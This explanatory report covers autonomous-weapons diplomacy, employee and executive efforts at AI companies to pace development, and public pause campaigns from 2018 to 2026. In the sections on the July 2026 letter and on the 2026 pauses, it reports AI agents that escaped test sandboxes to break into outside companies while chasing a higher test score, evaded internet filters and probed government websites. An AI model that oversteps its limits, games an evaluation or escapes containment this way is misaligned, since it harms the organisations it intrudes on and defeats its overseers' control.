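The General Assembly decides by majority, but its resolutions on disarmament are not binding. The table shows the votes in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every member state.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report by the secretary-general |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Informal consultations in New York |
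| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Complete the experts' text "with a view to future negotiations" |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiate an instrument |

The number of supporters has barely changed in four years, but they now request negotiations rather than a report. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) calls that year's resolution "extremely disappointing" because it did not ask states to start negotiating at once. The vote of 29 October 2026 went further than the 2025 resolution.

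Over the same period the United States moved the other way, voting for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 and against the next two. In 2026 Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea also voted against, while China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those abstaining. China says it favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured". Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls this deliberate ambiguity. The condition lets China support a treaty in principle without accepting any limit yet.

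Support for a treaty is weaker than the 163 votes suggest, because the resolution asked for an instrument, which need not be binding. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that have supported a binding instrument at some point, and more than 95 that did so at the November conference. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey did not vote against the resolution, but at the conference they wanted a non-binding agreement.

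### The conference of November 2026

Before the Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. The United States proposed five years of work on a non-binding instrument. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, suggested a compromise of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end of that period. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes Schialer's plan and the seven states' proposal.

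Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights, which Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) also describes. Russia was trying to stop the European Union from using the conference to denounce the war in Ukraine. Much of the later bargaining took place without civil society groups or observers. Russia was still refusing to agree on the last scheduled day, as Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) reported.

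The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November, after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". In the final decision, states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, confirmed the change of verb in *Countries at Geneva conference open path to pact on 'killer robots'* (The Times of Israel). The experts will work through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

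Diplomats told the *Guardian* that the Russian delegation was stalling in bad faith, while the American one was looking for a statement everyone could accept. Nobody knows whether the conference would have agreed to negotiate if Russia had relented. Under consensus rules, a reluctant government can stay quiet while another blocks agreement, so at least six states that opposed a binding treaty never had to show how far they would go to stop one.

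Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. According to the Associated Press report *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, carried by WFTV, she also conceded that the outcome might be seen as falling short, since Guterres had wanted a treaty by the end of the year. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and urged states to act on the General Assembly vote. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" and said that delay put civilians at risk.

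Nakamitsu's case rests on how the mandates have changed. In 2021 governments asked the experts for "possible measures", in 2023 for "a set of elements of an instrument" and in 2026 for an instrument. That is slow progress, but the campaign's objection is stronger because all three mandates include the words "by consensus". Russia will have the same veto in 2028 as it had in 2026, and the 2026 mandate gives it no new reason not to use it.

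### Why the landmine strategy fits badly

The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer had expected this kind of trouble in *How (Not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021). They compared the campaign with those against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions, and argued that the campaign was following a model designed for a different sort of weapon.

Autonomous weapons are harder to show the public than landmines, which a campaigner can hold up at a press conference. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many weapons, and nobody can see it. The phrase "killer robots" gives people something to picture, a machine from a film, but it also allows a government to say truthfully that it has no such machine and doesn't plan to build one. Landmine campaigners could also introduce people who had lost their legs. A campaign that hopes to prevent a weapon has no victims to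 introduce, and even after an attack it may be unclear whether a person or a program chose the target. The campaign against blinding lasers had few victims either, but people could easily imagine going blind.

Rosert and Sauer also doubted the argument that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers. Mines will never be able to, but software may improve, and a campaign that relies on its errors will become less persuasive as they become rarer. They preferred the argument that letting a machine decide to kill a person violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. They also thought that, because autonomy is a function rather than a category of weapon, a duty to keep humans in control would suit it better than a ban.

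Governments have partly followed the last suggestion, since the two-part proposal would regulate how armies use autonomy as well as prohibit some weapons. But their talks have moved away from dignity. The campaign complained in 2026 that delegates increasingly discussed only how autonomous weapons could comply with existing law. This suits states such as Russia, which say that existing law is enough. An appeal to dignity might have mobilised more of the public, but it probably would not have moved the Russian government, which faces little domestic pressure on the subject.

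### What use in war did to a preventive demand

In March 2021 a panel of UN experts reported that drones able to attack without a link to an operator had been used in fighting in Libya in 2020. The panel did not establish that the drones had killed anyone. Stop Killer Robots now says that armies are deploying autonomous weapons in Ukraine, and the Red Cross says such weapons "are already a reality".

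It is uncertain how widely autonomous weapons are used, and public information often does not show what part a human played in a given attack. Activists told the Associated Press that armed drones able to strike targets independently had appeared in some conflict zones but were not yet in wide use. In Ukraine, operators increasingly assign tasks to groups of drones instead of flying each one, but manufacturers quoted by RBC-Ukraine expect a human to keep deciding whether to strike.

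Campaigners have treated the deployments as a reason to hurry. The war in Ukraine makes the danger easier to explain, but it also weakens their original demand, which was to act before any army had something to lose. Landmines had been in use for decades when the campaign against them began, which helped the campaign because retired commanders could testify that mines had seldom mattered. Experience in Ukraine suggests that autonomy is militarily useful, because it lets a drone keep operating when jamming cuts the link to its pilot. The Red Cross replies that advanced weapons have not produced better outcomes for civilians. That answers the claim that these weapons make war more humane, but armies also want them in order to win.

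The retreat from a total ban began before the war, so the war did not cause it. In December 2021, two months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Human Rights Watch listed 40 countries that wanted a law to "ban and restrict" autonomous weapons. The list recorded China as favouring a ban only on their use, which would have left it free to develop them. The two-part proposal suits an army at war better than a total ban would, because the army could keep a drone that finishes an attack on a tank its operator has chosen. This may be why Ukraine, which has more reason than most states to want such weapons, was among those ready to support a new protocol in November.

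A ban on weapons that choose which people to kill would still be largely preventive. But weapons that attack vehicles may need little more than new software to attack people, so states could make that change faster than they could write a treaty about it.

### A treaty without the main producers

Campaigners have three ways to get around the veto. The first is to propose a new protocol under Article 8 of the CCW. Any party can do this in writing, and if a majority of the parties agrees, the UN must convene a conference open to all states. By August 2026, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the experts' text, one more than the 65 needed for a majority, though American opposition might stop some from following through. Article 8 also requires states to adopt a new protocol in the same way as the original convention, which they adopted by consensus in 1980, so opponents could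 claim the right to veto the final text.

The second way is a vote in the General Assembly to open negotiations, which is how the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons came about. The third is for willing states to negotiate on their own, as they did in the Ottawa process. Either could be quick. The Ottawa process produced the landmine treaty in 14 months, and Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told the conference that states could agree a treaty on autonomous weapons in 15.

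Moving faster would mean leaving out the countries that matter most. A treaty that Russia, the United States and Israel refused to join could influence them only through stigma, and violations would be hard to prove. A government could use a prohibited weapon and say that an operator had been in control, and the wreckage of a drone may not show whether a human approved the strike. Campaigners can monitor the landmine ban from public information because civilians who find a mine know what it is, but they could not monitor this treaty the same way.

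The states most exposed to attack would also hesitate to give up autonomous weapons. Five of Russia's neighbours have just left the landmine treaty, and they are unlikely to give up a more useful weapon while Russia keeps it.

Even so, an outside treaty could settle what counts as sufficient human control, which governments have disputed since 2014, and give arms companies and allied armies a standard to follow. American presidents twice adjusted their landmine policies to fit a treaty that the United States had rejected. An outside treaty on autonomous weapons would achieve much more if Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey joined, because all six develop advanced weapons and their membership could restrain real programmes. In November 2026, however, all six opposed a binding treaty.

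## Employees and executives inside AI companies, 2018–2026

Private companies build most frontier AI, so the people who work for them can try to restrain it without waiting for a treaty. In 2018, Google employees pushed the company out of a military contract. They wanted Google to stop one kind of work, whatever its rivals did. By 2026, staff and chief executives of rival companies were asking, sometimes in the same letter, for a way to slow the whole industry, which no company can do alone.

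### Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to find people and vehicles in drone video. Google supplied some of the software, but most of its staff learned of this only in early 2018. That April, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". About a dozen employees resigned over the project. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later Pichai published AI principles that ruled out weapons and surveillance that violated international norms, but he said Google would continue working with the armed forces in other ways.

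Employees almost certainly caused Google's decision to give up the contract. Google had wanted the work, and in internal emails that reporters obtained, staff hoped the business would grow to $250 million a year. No court or regulator was pressing the company to give it up. But Google was competing for a small number of machine-learning specialists, and angering them would have hurt the company more than losing one contract.

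The Pentagon still got its system. Palantir, a data-analysis company willing to do military work, became the main supplier of Maven software, and in 2024 the US Army gave it a contract worth up to $480 million. Google gradually returned to military work too. In 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. In 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against a contract with the Israeli government. On 4 February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles, less than seven years after making it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, and his colleague James Manyika justified the new principles by citing a global competition for leadership in AI, which they wanted democracies to win.

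The problem of substitutes came up again in 2026. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk". OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the terms Anthropic had rejected. Nearly a thousand employees of those two companies then signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their employers to resist as well (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*). This letter addressed the problem better than the Maven letter had, because it was directed at the companies most likely to take the work.

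### Why a company finds it hard to stop alone

Maven was a tiny part of Google's business, but frontier models are nearly all of Anthropic's. A company that stops improving its models will lose customers to competitors that keep improving theirs, and have less money for the computing power it needs to catch up. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

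Staff can also leave, or threaten to. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and he returned within five days. The dispute was about the board's trust in Altman, not a pause, but it showed how little a board can do when its engineers can work elsewhere. Competition for staff can also favour caution. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices.

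*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the pressure on rival developers as a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *e* if a rival does, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

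Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams have chosen the same *s*, and one considers cutting its safety by a small amount, *x*. Its chance of winning would rise by *x*/μ, and each extra win is worth *e* × *s*, the difference between winning and having a rival win. But in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway, its AI is now less likely to be safe, which lowers its payoff by *x*/*n* on average. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*ne*), so every team chooses that level, or full safety if the formula gives more than 1.

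Teams are less cautious when there are more of them, because a team's own recklessness hurts it only when it wins. With more rivals it wins less often, while the gain from cutting corners stays the same. If μ is 1 and *e* is one half, two teams both choose full safety, but five teams each choose a safety level of 0.4, so the winner causes a disaster six times in ten. If the teams can see one another's capabilities, the leader instead chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, up to full safety, so disaster is more likely when the race is close.

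In the model, teams compete for a single prize, choose their level of safety once, and cannot make agreements or learn from accidents. Real companies release a series of AI systems and can become more careful after a scare. Still, the result about the number of teams is awkward for dissenting employees, because those who leave a company over safety sometimes add a team to the race by starting another company, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI.

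AI companies that want to stop development together also face a legal obstacle. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn agreements to limit output, even those with a good purpose. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies can probably share safety research or adopt the same tests, but an agreement to delay better models would be much riskier. Even a public offer to stop if rivals stop might attract legal scrutiny, since the Federal Trade Commission has acted against companies that publicly invited a competitor to compete less. A law that imposes the same delay on everyone avoids this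 problem, because companies can obey it without making an agreement with one another.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training unilaterally if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had, in effect, adopted the leader's rule in the racing model, where the leader's level of safety depends on the size of its lead.

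In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how AI was speeding up the company's own research and warned of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic favoured a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped under the same conditions. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* summarised the argument that a company pausing alone would mostly hand the lead to whoever carried on.

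Street protesters had been asking chief executives for a conditional commitment, but Anthropic's was loose, because it named no rivals and did not specify who would oversee the arrangement. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician, said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that he did not think it was "a genuine call to slow down". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reported that OpenAI took a different position that week, saying that democratic governments should set the rules and that no single company should decide the pace.

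### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

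A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that companies might soon automate AI research, that AI could then advance faster than anyone could understand or control, and that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

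The letter launched with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A day later, Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,200 in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and the software developer Simon Willison gives a later count of 1,324. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI also endorsed the idea as a company. It said in a statement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, that the world might at some point need to pace AI development, and it offered to contribute to work led by the US government.

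John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the letter would help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. In an assurance game, such knowledge builds the confidence that restraint depends on. A researcher at OpenAI could now see that the scientists in charge at its rivals had the same fear. But the letter put little pressure on the companies. The Maven protesters had opposed their management, and some had resigned. In 2026 management signed too, and the letter contained no threat to withhold work. It was addressed to the government, which would lose no engineers by ignoring it.

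### Amodei's essay and his rivals' replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further than the employees and called for an immediate slowdown in AI improvement. He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face might have caused a catastrophe had they been more capable. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two of safety work on current models could now greatly reduce the risk.

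His plan had three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with employee-like access who would check whether it was following its own safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objects that outside observation does not slow development, and that every part of the plan that would slow it depended on somebody else.

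The objection is accurate, but it undervalues the first step, because evaluators could provide the verification that a conditional promise needs.

Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also develops frontier models, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* quotes Hassabis as saying the essay pointed "towards the right path forward". Of the three, only Altman had promised a specific action.

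Altman and Amodei appeared to disagree about competition law. According to The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Amodei wanted a government waiver so that companies could coordinate, while Altman said they need not wait for one. Both could be right, because each company can admit evaluators and publish its safety standards on its own, but competitors need a waiver to agree on how fast to go.

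### What the companies had carried out by December

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and paid for the work. The two companies already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had said in a published letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money, and acknowledged that nobody had settled the standards for access, reporting and funding.

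OpenAI moved more slowly. In October it was still "finalizing contracts" with outside assessors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had just dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators will learn less from staff when they most need the information.

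By December the evaluators' access had also proved narrower than promised. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz attributes this to the companies' wish to protect intellectual property, even where they mean well. Coe and Vaynman describe the same trade-off between access and secrecy in dealings between governments. The tests also have a technical limit. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that test results are weak evidence of how a model behaves outside the test settings. An evaluator could therefore more easily confirm that a company had delayed its training than that its model was safe.

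The companies had set no common limit on the pace of development. On 29 September, six of them signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included outside evaluation, but Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's essay.

On 30 November Amodei announced several steps that Anthropic was taking alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It had also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited the internal use of another, as Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports. It would try waiting 14 days before using any model that advanced the frontier to help build a more capable one.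 Staff could still use the model for safety and security research during that time if they had found it safe for internal use, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei wanted a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published their own essay hours later. They argued for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and said companies should prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

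### What caused the pauses

Four interruptions in 2026 went beyond words. The companies' explanations differ, and so does what became of each pause.

| | What stopped | Company's explanation | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | Some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | The Hugging Face breach | Yes |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cybersecurity tests, and riskier training environments for several weeks | Security and alignment work after breaches by its own models | Training yes, tests unclear |
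| OpenAI, from September | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | An agent evaded limits on internet access | Unclear |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | Higher security and alignment standards | No, January at the earliest |

Incidents caused the first three. By the end of July, Altman was saying that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the date the largest run restarted. Anthropic described its measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a month after disclosing that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

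The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the September pause to a new failure on 20 September, when an agent in training bypassed a filter and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press connected the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in additional safeguards, and only OpenAI could judge whether that condition was met.

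Anthropic gave a different reason for its November delay. Amodei said the company had raised the standards it must meet before training a more capable model, and that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Better security would protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, from theft. Since the weights are the company's most valuable property, delaying to improve security would make sense even for a company that cared only about profit.

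No company named public pressure as a cause, though none would have had much reason to. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October already mentioned a delay of more than a month, so neither the Democratic victories in the November elections nor the staff fears that Axios reported later that month can have caused the delay. Earlier criticism might have caused it. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned in the week of Amodei's first essay, saying that the industry was gambling with people's lives. Both reasons Amodei gave for slowing down predate the resignation, but it may have affected when Amodei published them.

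### Are the executives sincere?

Critics suspect that executives ask for joint restraint because they expect never to get it. Anthropic's record partly supports this suspicion. In February the company dropped a promise to stop alone, and four months later it offered to stop if rivals in several countries did too, which it had little reason to expect. Its later claim to have delayed a training run is hard to check because nobody outside the company had seen the original date. Tech Trenches makes this complaint but still believes that Anthropic delayed something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

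We can learn little about a company's motives, however, from its insistence on joint restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down would refuse to go first, and so would one that only wants to look responsible. What a company gives up is better evidence. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that Amodei called a delay of six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic had released new versions of its leading models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, and the shares rose on the day he publicised the delay. The delay probably cost the company something, but less than stopping sales would have.

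He put the gap between American and Chinese models at 6 to 12 months. If that is right, the leading American companies could all have delayed by six weeks without losing their lead over China. Fear of China is therefore a poor reason to refuse a short joint delay, though a better reason to refuse a long pause.

The other suspicion is that large companies want rules that their smaller competitors can't afford. Axios reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Sacks argued that large companies could absorb the fixed costs, but the many businesses that adapt small models could not. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants regulation but distrusts Amodei as an advocate for it, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

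Amodei answers that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". His proposed rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, leave states free to go further, and preserve the companies' liability for harm. This meets most of Sacks's objection, as long as regulators don't apply "near the frontier" to small models. The waiting period would most restrict whoever had the most advanced model. But Amodei also supported tighter limits on chip exports, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. His proposals could both reduce the danger and help his company, so Congress would have to judge each rule by its effects.

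*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. Several employees worried that executives would choose profit over safety, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*, and some wanted to stop training new models altogether. They could refuse to do the work, as the Maven protesters did. If staff at only one company refused, its rival would keep training, so staff at both would have to refuse together. American competition law treats workers more leniently than their employers and lets them organise across rival companies, but it is uncertain whether that protection would cover a strike against building a model.

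## Petitions, marches and walkouts for an AI pause, 2023–2026

Most people who fear AI don't work for the companies that build it, so they can't protest by refusing to build it. Since 2023 some of them have signed petitions, marched past the companies' offices and walked out of classes to demand a pause. The campaigns disagree about what should stop, who should stop it and what would end the pause. Their crowds have been small, even though polls find most Americans think AI is developing too fast.

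### What each campaign wanted stopped

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the first demand for a pause to attract wide attention. In this open letter, the institute asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to cover every key developer and to be verifiable by outsiders, and it called on governments to impose one if the companies delayed. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No company paused, and Musk announced his own AI company that July.

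The letter set its limit at GPT-4, which would have let OpenAI's rivals spend the six months catching up. A freeze on all new training would instead preserve the leaders' advantage. David Bellamy, who works at an institute backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best American ones. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), he argues that an industry-wide freeze would let the owner of the strongest model dominate the market. Any pause therefore favours some developers over others, depending largely on what it stops.

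PauseAI, an international group founded in 2023, wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI development until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. It sets no time limit. The group would prefer a treaty, but its *Theory of Change* also argues that the whole industry would have to pause if Nvidia, TSMC or ASML stopped work. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used for training, TSMC makes them, and ASML supplies the machines that TSMC needs. PauseAI calls such a stoppage a unilateral pause, but for AI developers it would be a joint one, since they would all lose their supply of new chips together. They would still have the chips they had already installed, however, and Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei would gain customers.

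The October 2025 statement against superintelligence, also from the Future of Life Institute, drew signatures from people who agree on little else, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, an ally of President Trump. It was easier to sign than the 2023 letter because it would prohibit something that doesn't exist yet and leave current products alone. The prohibition would also be harder to apply, because nobody can say beforehand which training run will produce superintelligence. The idea was already popular. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reported a 2023 survey of 1,118 Americans in which 63% of voters said regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates caution, commissioned the survey.

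In September 2025 two men went on hunger strike. Guido Reichstadter, outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, demanded that the company immediately stop developing advanced AI. Outside Google DeepMind in London, former AI safety researcher Michael Trazzi asked only that Demis Hassabis promise to release no new frontier models if the other companies stopped too (tportal's *Dvojica aktivista štrajkaju glađu zbog*).

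Trazzi built his next campaign, Stop the AI Race, around that conditional commitment. The group wants the chief executive of every major AI company to promise publicly to pause if every other major company in the world credibly does so, Financial Express (2026) reports. In January 2026, Hassabis answered "I think so" when asked about a collective pause. In September, Altman told staff that OpenAI would slow down alongside its rivals, according to The Irish Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026).

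An executive can make this promise without losing customers, so it is easier to obtain than a pause. But it depends on every other major company, including those in China, so one refusal would release everyone. Trazzi's group also wants an international agreement that covers China. Under this agreement, people could keep using existing AI while researchers moved from training larger models to safety work and narrower applications, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*.

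Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions launched Irreplaceable, which called to "freeze AI", in August 2026. It aims for federal legislation, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). Organisers of the national walkout on 20 October demanded a pause on new AI development until the public had more say in how AI is used, a share of the economic benefits and stronger safety protections, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout calling for a pause*.

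None of those conditions concerns another country, whereas Randall Forsberg's freeze applied to both superpowers. Irreplaceable borrowed the word "freeze" and used the 1982 rally in its publicity, but the demand it took to Congress would restrain American developers whatever China did. Some local organisers asked for less. One in Denver told Denver7 that he wanted a moratorium in Colorado and "real guardrails" on data centres.

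### How many people came

The London march in February 2026 was the largest AI protest held in Britain up to then. PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a new British group that wants citizens' assemblies with legal power to decide how AI develops. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* notes that a PauseAI protest the previous summer had attracted only a few dozen people. Attendance counts for the main events come from different kinds of sources, and some come from the organisers.

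| Event in 2026 | Turnout | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| London, February | About 300 at the peak | An estimate in Transformer, counter not named |
| | 500 over the day, including a discussion afterwards | Pull the Plug |
| San Francisco, March | Nearly 200 | Trazzi, the organiser |
| San Francisco, 11 July | Over 200 | *San Francisco Chronicle*, cited by Hindustan Times |
| | About 400 | Financial Express, counter not named |
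| US walkout, 20 October | About two dozen outside OpenAI | KQED |
| London, November | "Hundreds" | Yeni Şafak |

The freeze rally of June 1982 drew at least 750,000 people, more than a thousand times as many as the largest of these marches.

The October walkout spread much more widely than the earlier protests. UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development*, summarising a France 24 report, says it took place in more than 50 cities, while KQED's count of 50 includes both cities and college campuses. But the number of places is a poor guide to the number of protesters if two dozen people came to OpenAI's headquarters.

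Interest in joining has grown faster than attendance. PauseAI told a reporter that weekly volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and reached 681 in the week that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic (Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*). Signing up online takes a minute, so many of these people may never march. The timing suggests that news about AI drew them in more than PauseAI's own efforts did.

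### From a march to a treaty

PauseAI has published an account of how protest could produce a treaty. In this account, protests attract news coverage, even when small, because the subject is new. Coverage alerts the public and brings in members, who then write to politicians and meet them until the politicians feel responsible for acting. A few governments open negotiations, perhaps at a summit, and other countries join later.

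There is good evidence that marches attract press coverage. Newspapers in India, for example, reported a march of a few hundred people in San Francisco. Coverage can also change public opinion, though the campaign may not lack public support. In a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, two months before the London march, 8 in 10 already preferred careful development to rapid development aimed at staying ahead of countries like China (Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

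The best evidence that rallies influence legislators comes from a study of the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009. Rain kept people away in some places, and because it had nothing to do with local politics, economists could treat it almost as an experiment. In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Madestam, Shoag and colleagues found that places with dry weather, and so bigger rallies, later produced more Republican votes, and that their representatives voted more conservatively in Congress. The October walkout also consisted of local events held on the same day, but the Tea Party brought out hundreds of thousands of people and could work through one party's candidates.

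The size and unity of a protest also affect how politicians respond to it. In *Demonstrating Power*, Wouters and Walgrave (2017) showed Belgian politicians television news items about a demonstration, edited so that the crowd differed in size, unity, commitment and respectability. Larger and more united crowds had the most effect on how important the politicians thought the issue was, what position they took and what they intended to do. AI protests have so far been small, and the protesters march for many different reasons.

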